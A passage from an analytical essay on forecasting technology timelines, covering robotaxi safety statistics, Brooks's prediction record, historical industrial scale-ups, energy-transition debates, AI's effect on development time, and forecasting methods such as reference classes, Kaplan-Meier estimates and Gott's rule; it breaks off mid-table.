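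Deaths are much rarer than requests for help. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. If nobody dies during the test, the distance is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

F is the highest acceptable death rate per mile, and C is the confidence required. The formula comes from the chance of driving n miles without a death, (1 − F)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a fleet with a death rate of F must have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. For very small rates, n is about 3/F, which here is about 275 million miles.

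A single run without a death gives only an upper limit on the death rate, so other tests need many more miles. The last column uses Waymo's current rate of 200 million miles a year.

| What the test has to establish | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop | Time at Waymo's current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
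| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11.3 billion | 520 years | 57 years |
| Injury rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 161 million | 7.3 years | 10 months |

The two comparisons in the bottom rows assume that the cars really are 20% safer and give the test an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Detecting a larger improvement would take fewer miles, but no fleet could pass the test on deaths at this confidence level with fewer than 275 million miles.

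*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles the shortest test requires, but that test allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate in this comparison includes every death, regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in about ten months at its current rate. With two deaths, it rises to 578 million.

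The evidence on less serious crashes is much stronger. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference too large to be due to chance. Waymo's own figures are even better, with 841 fewer injury crashes over the 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. But Waymo chooses where and in what weather it operates, and it changes its software often, so past results may not apply to a new version or a snowy city.

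This arithmetic did not determine when Waymo launched its first driverless service. When the service opened in 2020, Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. Regulators accepted a small fleet in an easy area before anyone could establish its death rate. Rare failures probably affect the date of general availability more through what happens after launch.

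Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a driverless service in San Francisco when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise was not fully open about the accident. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

A problem that is harmless in one car can be serious when it affects many at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. A test with only a few cars might never have exposed the problem.

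### Brooks's scorecards

In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that senior executives made about self-driving cars, mostly in 2017. The deadlines for 18 of these had passed by the end of 2025, and he judges that none had come true. All 18 depended on the same technology, so they are closer to one failed forecast than to 18 independent ones.

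Brooks's own record is much better, but the format of his predictions helps. He mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Like the fusion forecast of "at least 25 years", such a prediction is wrong only if progress is faster than expected, so a long delay never counts against it.

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, he agreed that Waymo appeared to have such a service in San Francisco, eight years early. He didn't mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff sometimes guide the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

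In mid-2026 he used a looser rule, agreeing to count services with remote help, to judge another prediction: that 50 of the 100 largest American cities would not have such services before 2028. He declared himself right 18 months early. Under the same rule, the San Francisco prediction would look much more like a miss.

Brooks's early call also assumed that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026, and so would need five times as many in 2027. Waymo grew faster. It was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) and in 15 by 20 October, with another dozen in preparation (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Those would bring it to only 27 metropolitan areas, but one area can contain several of the 100 largest cities, as Phoenix does, so the count of cities will be higher. Brooks will probably still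 be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

He has also been too optimistic. He thought electric cars could reach 30% of American sales as early as 2027, but their share was below 8.5% for most of 2025.

### Slow diffusion and fast adoption

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains the delays by separating research from large-scale use. He estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He says software then takes 20 years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses wait to see how it works for others and dislike changing their routines. Hardware takes longer, and reshaping the whole economy takes more than 50 years.

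His main software example is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that he says Microsoft adopted in 2012. That end point is late, because Linux already ran a large share of the world's web servers by then. An earlier end point would cut the 20 years by about half.

AI services have gained users much faster. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. That was about 2% of the world's internet users, close to the 2.5% that the technologies in Bento and Wilson's study took 22 years on average to reach. In October 2026, CNA reported Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival to Dots, in a month and a half.

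However, many people can start using a product before it changes much of their work. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024. The internet had reached only 20% two years after its first mass-market product. But they estimated that people were using AI in just 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then.

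Brooks's 20 years therefore seems too long for getting people to try AI software, but it may be closer for organisations that have to rebuild their procedures around it. ChatGPT's early users already had phones, computers and internet connections, so OpenAI had to supply only the computing. Waymo has to supply the cars, so to serve twice as many people at rush hour it needs roughly twice as many, and somewhere to charge them.

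## Unusually fast scale-ups and the effect of AI on development time

A few technologies have gone from a government or company decision to large-scale output within several years, and some within months. In the best-known cases, other people had already done much of the development before that decision. Optimists about fusion and AI hardware still cite these cases as evidence that the usual delays come from a lack of money or urgency.

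### Five fast cases

| Case | Start | End | Spending | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | May 1940: Roosevelt calls for 50,000 a year | 1944: about 96,000 built | About $45 billion, 1940–45 | Most of the designs, and a small aircraft industry |
| French nuclear power | 1974: government announces its plan | 1982: almost 40% of electricity | About €96 billion in 2010 prices, for all 58 reactors | A licensed American design and a national utility |
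| Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine | January 2020: scientists publish the virus's genome | December 2020: first authorised doses | About $32 billion from the US government for all mRNA vaccines by March 2022 | Decades of mRNA research, and drug factories |
| British gas turbines | About 1990: first orders | 1995: 20% of peak capacity | Very roughly £3 billion, mostly private | Turbines on sale abroad since 1970 |
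| xAI's Colossus data centre | About May 2024 | September 2024: 100,000 chips | Probably $3–4 billion, mostly for chips | An empty factory and chips in volume production |

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 16 times as many in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. Nearly all the combat types they mass-produced were flying or in design before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Even so, Ford took about three years to reach mass production of the B-24 bomber, which had first flown in 1939. It broke ground on its Willow Run factory in spring 1941, finished only 56 bombers in 1942 and reached one an hour in 1944. The newer B-29 took more than four years to go from the army's request to its first combat mission, and mechanics had to rework many of the finished planes before sending them overseas.

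France's nuclear programme was also slower than its planners wanted. They proposed 80 plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000, but France built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, according to Sovacool's *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016). Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 10% in 1978 to almost 40% in 1982. The 10% came from earlier orders, because the first reactors ordered under the plan didn't reach the grid until 1980. Arnulf Grubler, who studies how technologies spread, attributes the programme's speed to centralised decisions, stable regulation, standard designs and a utility with enough engineers to manage construction itself.

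The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine is the strongest example of a fast scale-up, because no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. But researchers had injected mRNA into mice by 1990 and had published a way to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus in 2017. Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped trial stages and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They still halved their 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million because suppliers needed longer to provide the ingredients, but they made about 3 billion doses in 2021.

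British power companies had a much easier job. They could buy a type of turbine that foreign customers had used for 20 years, and the country already had gas pipelines. The government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, at about the time the European restriction on gas ended, and the new owners wanted plants that were cheap and quick to build.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built Colossus in 122 days. It moved into an empty appliance factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first. The county issued a permit for the turbines only in July 2025. xAI had argued that temporary ones didn't need it. In Abilene, Texas, builders started OpenAI's much larger data centre on an empty site in June 2024, and the first racks of Nvidia chips arrived about a year later.

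### Did these cases share the same advantages?

The five cases only partly fit the explanation that scale-ups are fast when they have a proven design, a guaranteed buyer and factories that can switch to the new product.

| Case | Proven design | Guaranteed buyer | Usable factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| French nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Covid-19 vaccine | No | Yes | Yes |
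| British gas turbines | Yes | Mostly, through long-term contracts | Yes, mainly abroad |
| Colossus | Yes | Yes, xAI itself | Yes |

Converted car factories mattered less in wartime than people often think. Car companies made more than half of the aircraft engines but less than a tenth of the complete aircraft. Willow Run was a new building, and the government paid for most of the new aircraft plants. France also had to expand its factories for large reactor parts.

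A committed buyer is the most consistent advantage, but it isn't enough. Northvolt had large orders from carmakers and still couldn't get its battery factory to run properly. The German company CureVac had a large order from the European Union and used the same general technology as Pfizer and BioNTech, but its first Covid-19 vaccine performed poorly in trials. The US government backed six vaccine candidates, and its regulator had authorised three by the end of February 2021. That is an excellent result for vaccine development, but it is still only half the candidates after 14 months of nearly unlimited demand.

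A fusion company may find a buyer, as Helion has, but it doesn't have a proven design or a factory that already makes something similar. The development of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine suggests that a company can sometimes do without a proven design if it can test the product quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech could give a candidate to tens of thousands of people and count infections within months. Engineers can't test full-sized fusion plants that quickly, because each one takes years to build.

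### Sovacool and his critics

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, started the main academic dispute about fast energy transitions with *How Long Will It Take?* (2016). Historians such as Vaclav Smil had argued that energy transitions take decades or centuries. Sovacool responded with ten transitions that took between 1 and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. He mostly measured the time a technology took to grow from 1% to 25% of a national market.

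Improved cookstoves went from less than 1% of the Chinese market in 1982 to more than 80% by 1998. Indonesia raised the number of gas stoves from 3 million to 43.3 million in three years by giving households a free stove and gas cylinder and cutting subsidies for kerosene. The Netherlands got less than 2% of its energy from gas in 1959, when it discovered a giant gas field, and half by 1971.

The stove programmes account for more than four-fifths of the people in Sovacool's total. They show that a government can quickly distribute a simple product once it is finished, but not how long development took.

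Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had compared different things. Their first complaint is about the end point. The historical studies he cites usually count to 50% of the market, so Grubler and colleagues double the durations of his cases to make them comparable. This correction is too large. They describe the spread of technologies with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and on that curve the time needed to go from a market share of *a* to one of *b* is

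$$t = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right]$$

where k measures how fast the technology spreads. Going from 1% to 25% takes 3.5/k, and going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/k. The higher threshold therefore adds about 31%, not 100%. American air conditioning, Sovacool's slowest case, would take 21 years instead of 16, and not the 32 that doubling gives. The western European transitions that Grubler and colleagues use for comparison took 47 to 69 years, so the choice of threshold explains little of the gap.

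Their other objections are stronger. Sovacool counts Brazil's switch to cars that can run on petrol or ethanol as a one-year transition because these cars quickly took over new sales, reaching 90% in 2009. But they made up only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and domestically produced ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Similarly, every new car in the United States had a catalytic converter within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one.

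Grubler and colleagues also argue that most of Sovacool's cases start late in a technology's life or replace one product with a similar one. Railways show how much the second point matters. Diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam in 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, because they could use the same tracks. Upgrading the tracks took 26 and 27 years, respectively. Building the American rail network took 54 years, and building all the country's transport networks took 80. The close match between the two countries suggests that the size of the task mattered more than the political system.

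Cost and profit explain much of the remaining variation. Grubler and colleagues cite studies of 34 industrial innovations, which took from 2 years (tin cans in American brewing) to 52 years (a device used in British textile mills) to spread. In one of the studies, an innovation that required twice the initial investment had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

Sovacool has a good reply about starting dates, because his critics also have to choose one. Smil says that oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but its share rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925. Brazil's shift to cars that can run on ethanol took one year counted from the national programme, but more than 80 counted from the first Brazilian engine that could use ethanol. Sovacool concludes that both sides are partly right, and that future transitions may be faster because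 planners can learn from earlier ones. Sovacool and Geels (2016), in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, later called for more attention to cases in which falling costs or better technology speed up adoption.

Grubler and colleagues accept that extreme demand may shorten even the early phase. They cite the three technologies that Bento and Wilson link to the Second World War, when companies also shared their intellectual property. Gross and colleagues say researchers disagree partly because they use different end points.

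Sovacool's cases are a reasonable guide to how fast a country could adopt a fusion plant that already worked well and was on sale elsewhere. Grubler and colleagues' longer periods are closer to what the first company and the first country would face. French nuclear power took 11 years in Sovacool's table and 39 in Gross and colleagues', which starts with a proposal made in 1941.

### How much time can AI save?

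If AI speeds up development, past development times could be a poor guide to future ones. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best-documented example. OpenAI says its models helped the team go from initial design to tape-out in nine months by exploring possible designs and shortening the cycle of measuring and checking them. The models also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. After the chips arrived, AI helped engineers get good performance within two months from three models that weren't in the original plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as experts' code.

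OpenAI's claim that AI sped up its chip design is hard to test because it had no second team designing the same chip without AI. If AI accounts for the whole difference between nine months and the usual 18 to 24, it shortened the time from design to full output by between a fifth and a third. The true reduction is probably smaller, since Broadcom, an experienced partner, did much of the work and the nine months exclude earlier planning.

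AI also does a growing share of the research at leading labs, where researchers have largely stopped writing their own code. Better AI models can therefore arrive sooner, and they may help design the next chip or reactor. But design is only one stage. If it takes up a fraction f of a project lasting T years, and AI makes it s times as fast, the new duration is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

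Suppose design takes up 30% of a ten-year path and AI makes design ten times as fast. Design time falls from 3 years to 0.3, and the total from 10 years to 7.3. Even instant design would leave 7 years, so making the AI a thousand times faster would save less than four more months.

The saving is larger where desk work takes up more of the schedule. In RAND's sample of chemical plants, project definition and engineering took 34 of the 90 months, on average. Doing both ten times as fast would cut the total to about 60 months, if the stages didn't overlap.

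Other stages depend on physical processes. Crews have to pour concrete and install machines, and suppliers have to build new factories before they can expand. AI can't shorten a 10,000-hour operating test either.

Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing tests by heating the part. If every extra 10°C doubles the rate of the chemical reaction that damages it, an extra 50°C makes the reaction 32 times as fast, and a 20-year test takes seven and a half months. This works only if the heat doesn't cause new kinds of damage. Fusion engineers have no comparable shortcut for whole components, because nobody has a strong enough source of fusion neutrons to test them.

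AI could make licensing somewhat faster by drafting applications and helping regulators read them. But regulators would still need test results, public hearings and someone willing to take responsibility for the decision.

The formula may understate what AI can do, because it assumes that AI doesn't change how many physical tests a project needs. A company might expect to build five prototypes in a row, each taking 18 months. If AI helped it choose better designs and it needed only three, it would save three years. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have shown that AI can help predict the result of a test. Before they fired the December 2022 laser shot, their machine-learning model gave it a 74% chance of ignition. However, the model had learned from earlier shots as well as simulations, and the laboratory's older simulations had wrongly predicted success by 2012. A company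 developing a new type of machine has few earlier results to train a model on.

AI helps most where engineers can check its work quickly. They can test a circuit in a simulator or time a program within minutes. Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The people who had written those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day, and left more than half of the budget for AI models unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging, and labs have since released stronger models.

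### Normal technology or an industrial explosion?

The team behind that experiment includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's largest effects to take decades. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI's importance to that of electricity and don't expect its progress to stall. They argue that a new capability has little effect until developers turn it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt, and that each of these stages has its own speed limit.

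Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the current example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of failing to modernise are obvious.

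Their main reply to people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly is that many limits lie outside the AI system. An AI system cannot fix a shortage of test data or a slow institution just by redesigning itself. This fits the evidence on chips and fusion, where something other than design often holds up production. But "decades" is a long time for all of AI's effects to take, given how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and programmers handed over their coding to AI.

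Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, think physical industry could grow far faster than it ever has. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. They also consider the case for an economy that doubles every week.

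Forethought has also interviewed Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, who has made a more cautious calculation. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do all the work humans do, including operating robots, but that no other technology improves. He uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it needs.

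The method measures how fast machines could produce more machines. As an invented example, suppose equipment worth $100 can make another $70 worth of equipment a year after covering materials and wear. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in about 16 months. Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy can't do this because there would be no workers to run the extra factories.

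Binder answers objections about slow adoption by arguing that organisations would take on AI workers much as they take on skilled employees, without having to learn a new technology, and that a few years of delay would not stop the growth. He adds that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He accepts that regulation could slow the process, but argues that any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

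Narayanan and Kapoor's best response is that Binder assumes the difficult part is already done. His calculation starts when AI can do every job at a competitive price, and he accepts that current systems are not close to that. It shows what would be possible after that point but gives no date for reaching it. After examining nine objections, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes with similar caution that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unjustified, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

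American aircraft production doubled every year during the war, so Binder's growth rate has a precedent in one industry. But aircraft makers could draw workers, aluminium and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

Binder's calculation is also little help in estimating the time from a demonstration to a first commercial unit. He assumes production methods from 2017, so every machine in his model was already in use. Under his assumptions, robots could copy existing gas turbines and solar panels very quickly, but someone would still have to get a fusion plant working before robots could copy it. Even with proven equipment, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after such AI arrives, because power stations need so much capital.

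## Turning the historical record into a forecast

None of the durations, success rates and overruns in the historical record gives a date for a particular company. A forecaster has to decide which of them apply, combine them, and revise the result as news comes in. One workable method has seven steps:

1. Fix the end milestone, and write down what would count as reaching it.
2. Choose two or three reference classes.
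3. Estimate separately the chance that the project ever arrives and the time it takes if it does.
4. Count unfinished cases as censored.
5. Split the remaining path into stages.
6. Adjust for what is unusual about the case.
7. Update when a milestone passes or slips.

The first step, defining the milestone, is easy to get wrong. Mati_Roy (2020), in *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus for a date. The National Ignition Facility passed scientific breakeven in December 2022. Within two weeks Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous", so people who had forecast the physics well got no credit. Some physicists use "ignition" for a gain above 1, and others for a reaction that keeps going without outside heating.

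### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of their own plans and overestimate the benefits. They blamed the inside view, in which a planner thinks through the steps of the project at hand and ignores how similar projects turned out. Their remedy was the outside view, which starts from the results of those similar projects.

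Reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying the outside view. Suppose ten comparable factories overran their schedules by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 100 and 150%, and a company plans to build a new one in four years. The median overrun is 35%, so an even-odds forecast is 5.4 years. Nine of the ten overran by 100% or less, so to be about 90% sure, the company should allow eight years.

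Kahneman and Tversky relied on a small set of laboratory experiments. Flyvbjerg later applied their idea to large collections of real projects, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* presents the first practical use, in transport planning. For railways, his data imply that planners have to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the chance of an overrun to 10%. Britain was the first European country to require the method for government-sponsored transport projects, according to Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues in *Reference class forecasting*.

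### Does the method improve accuracy?

Reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost and duration from the outcomes of similar past projects, has mostly worked well, but the evidence comes from projects much more familiar than a fusion plant. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with two standard methods on real project data. Monte Carlo simulation draws a random duration for each task in the plan and repeats this thousands of times, while earned value management extrapolates from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

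Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favourable but mixed results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best cost forecasts before the design was finished, but methods that used detailed estimates did better afterwards. That makes sense, because a finished design contains information about the building that other buildings can't supply.

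Other results were less encouraging. A long study of one very large Danish public project found no improvement in its cost estimates. Traditional methods sometimes gave better estimates of the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants. Among 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

Most of these studies examined costs, and nearly all covered things people had built many times before. They give good reason to expect the outside view to be more accurate than a developer's own early estimate, but little evidence of how accurately it predicts the schedule of a first-of-a-kind plant.

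Researchers disagree about whether overruns come mainly from optimism or from honest error, but the cause matters less for forecasting than for assigning blame. If factories of some type usually take 35% longer than planned, adding 35% to the planned time improves the forecast as long as whatever causes the delays persists. Gaming is a bigger problem, because a sponsor who knows that officials will add 40% can submit a lower estimate.

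Forecasters can combine the two views. In one simulation study, a forecast that started from the reference class and then adjusted it using a model of the specific project had a smaller error than a forecast based on either alone. The seven steps above follow that order.

### Choosing the reference class

Every project belongs to many reference classes, and statistics can't determine which one is right. eight2late's *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) objects that when managers take probabilities from "relevant" past data, someone first has to decide what is relevant. The choice of class can easily matter more than the calculation. With the average overruns in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, a fusion plant planned to take five years would take 5 years if it resembled solar farms, 6.8 if it resembled coal, oil and gas plants, and 8.3 if it resembled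 nuclear reactors.

In a study of 52 projects, narrowing the class by matching projects on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate but the results less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects. For fusion power plants, the narrowest class is empty. Brown, Lux and Cowan, who studied how to cost such plants, recommend using other kinds of projects that are about as new and complex.

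The choice of classes is a judgement, but a forecaster can make it hard to abuse by picking the classes and writing down the reasons before looking at the durations. Using two or three classes also shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. In the fusion example, the forecast for construction is a range of about 5 to 8 years, weighted towards the upper end because a first fusion plant has little in common with a solar farm. Reporting only the average would hide the largest source of uncertainty.

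Developers usually object that their case is different. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 to "avoid the fallacy that the past is prologue", according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). He argued that large-scale computing, AI, better materials and newly trained engineers are speeding up physical technologies. He may be right, but his company had the same advantages and is still about two years late with SPARC. His argument is a reason to shorten the forecast for stages those advances affect, such as design, but not to discard the historical record for construction and start-up.

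### Counting the unfinished cases

A reference class of recent companies always includes some that are still trying. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the two American statisticians who published it in 1958. It works out the share of cases still waiting after each arrival:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here n_i is the number of cases still waiting just before time t_i, and d_i is the number that arrive at that time. An unfinished case counts in n_i until its last observation, then drops out.

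In a hypothetical example, eight companies each had a working prototype. Four delivered a first commercial unit 3, 6, 8 and 11 years after their prototypes. The other four were still working on theirs when the data ended, 5, 9, 12 and 14 years after their prototypes.

| Years since prototype | Companies still waiting just before | Arrivals | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
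| 6 | 6 | 1 | 87.5% × 5/6 = 72.9% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 72.9% × 4/5 = 58.3% |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 58.3% × 2/3 = 38.9% |

The estimated chance of arriving within 11 years is therefore 61%, and the median wait is 11 years. Dropping the four unfinished companies would reduce the median to 7 years and make it seem that every company arrives by year 11. Counting them all as failures would give a 50% chance, which is too low because two of them had not yet had 11 years to arrive.

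Bankrupt companies need different treatment because they have no chance of arriving, whereas the method assumes that a company that leaves the data has the same prospects as those that stay. If the company last seen at year 5 had closed that year, the chance of arriving within 11 years would fall to 54%. This is one reason to make a separate estimate of the chance of ever arriving.

With only eight cases, the 61% is also very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 28% to 94%. If no case in a class has reached the milestone, as with fusion plants, the curve stays at 100% and gives no duration, so the forecaster has to take a duration from another class.

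### The rule that remaining time resembles elapsed time

Some forecasters fall back on the age of the effort itself. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 that something that has lasted a time t_p will last at least Y times as long again with probability

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

where t_f is the time still to come. It has an even chance of lasting as long again. Gott's argument is that an observer is probably not looking at a special moment, and so is equally likely to be anywhere between the start and the end.

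Research on controlled fusion began in the 1950s, roughly 70 years ago. By Gott's rule, the wait for a fusion plant has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next 10 years and a 22% chance of ending in the next 20. These odds depend on the start date, which the forecaster has to choose. If the forecaster counts from Helion's 2014 prediction instead, Helion's wait for net energy has a 45% chance of ending in the next 10 years.

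It also has a more basic flaw, which Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, set out. Suppose that someone walks into a cinema and learns that the film began 100 minutes ago. Gott's rule gives an even chance of another 100 minutes, but anyone who knows how long films last would expect it to end soon. The observer is equally likely to be anywhere in the film only before learning how long it has been running. After that, the right calculation uses the survival curve for similar cases:

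$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{S\big((1+Y)\,t_p\big)}{S(t_p)}$$

In the invented sample, 58.3% of companies had still not reached mass production 8 years after demonstration, and 38.9% had not after 11 years. A company that has not reached mass production by year 8 therefore has a one in three chance of doing so within the next three years.

Caves cites Gott's 1996 prediction, made with 95% confidence, that the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series between 1999 and 5077. They had last won in 1917, and they won again in 2005. Gott's rule implied a 10% chance of a win by then, whereas assuming that every major-league team had an equal chance each year would have implied 26%. When the number of competitors is known, a long losing streak is poor evidence about next season.

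Another version of the rule uses an average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, assumes that expected remaining life is proportional to current age and shows that lifetimes then follow a power law. If the average remaining time equals the elapsed time, the chance of lasting as long again is 25%, compared with 50% under Gott's rule, because a few very long cases pull up the average. The median remaining time is 41% of the elapsed time, or 29 years for fusion instead of Gott's 70.

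How a long wait should change a forecast depends on the cause of the wait. When a crew is pouring concrete for a plant, the remaining wait shrinks as the work gets done. If the chance of success is the same every year, as with the decay of a radioactive atom, the time already spent waiting makes no difference. But when nobody knows how hard the problem is, each year without success is evidence that it is harder than people thought, and the expected remaining wait can grow.

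Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist at a fusion start-up, thinks fusion has behaved like the last of these. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), he recalls hearing that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 20 years away when the research was 20 years old. Published forecasts don't fit this pattern in later decades, because the expected wait in Takeda and colleagues' curve was slightly shorter in 2022 than in 1992.

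Turchi also describes an exception. People used to joke that electric rocket engines were always 30 years away too, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Engineers could build and test new versions often, which gave progress a time scale. Caves similarly concludes from the mathematics that Gott's rule is suitable only when a process has no identifiable time scale. A company with a construction schedule and a list of required tests has one, so a forecast by stages should be better than Gott's rule.

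### A worked example in three stages

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has a working laboratory device and must complete three more stages to reach volume production: an engineering prototype (median 4 years), a first commercial unit (5 years), and a factory ramp (6 years).

Each duration follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of outcomes then lie between 61% and 165% of the median, which is 2.4 to 6.6 years for the first stage. The distribution has a long right-hand tail because a stage can run many years late but can't take less than zero time.

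The medians add up to 15 years, but the median total is about 16 if the stages are independent. This is because long delays are bigger than early finishes, and with three stages there is a good chance that at least one runs long. No simple formula gives the exact distribution of the total, so forecasters usually have a computer draw a random duration for each stage, add the three, and repeat this many thousands of times.

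If the same problem slows every stage, such as a weak design or a shortage of money, the durations move together. In the extreme case the total is

$$T = 15\,e^{0.5Z}$$

where Z is a single draw from a standard bell curve. The chance of arriving by time t is then the chance of ever finishing, q, multiplied by the chance F(t) that a project that does finish has done so by then:

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = q\,F(t)$$

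| | Independent stages | Stages that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median total | 16 years | 15 years |
| 90th percentile | 24 years | 28 years |
| Done within 10 years, if ever | 5% | 21% |
| Done within 20 years, if ever | 76% | 72% |
| Arrival within 10 years, with q = 30% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Arrival within 20 years, with q = 30% | 23% | 22% |

Linking the stages changes the probability of arrival within 10 years by a factor of four, but barely changes it for 20 years. A very early arrival requires all three stages to go well, which is much more likely if they share a cause. Real projects fall somewhere between fully independent and fully linked stages, so a forecaster could reasonably say 2% to 5% for 10 years and a little over 20% for 20.

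This developer has no median arrival date because its chance of arrival never rises above 30%. The estimate of "about 16 years" applies only if the developer succeeds, a condition that headlines tend to leave out.

### Overlaps, suppliers and missed dates

The independent case is a convenient starting point for adjustments. In this table, all the periods count from the original start date.

| Change | Arrival within 10 years | Arrival within 20 years |
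|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23% |
| Ramp begins two years before the previous stage ends | 5% | 25% |
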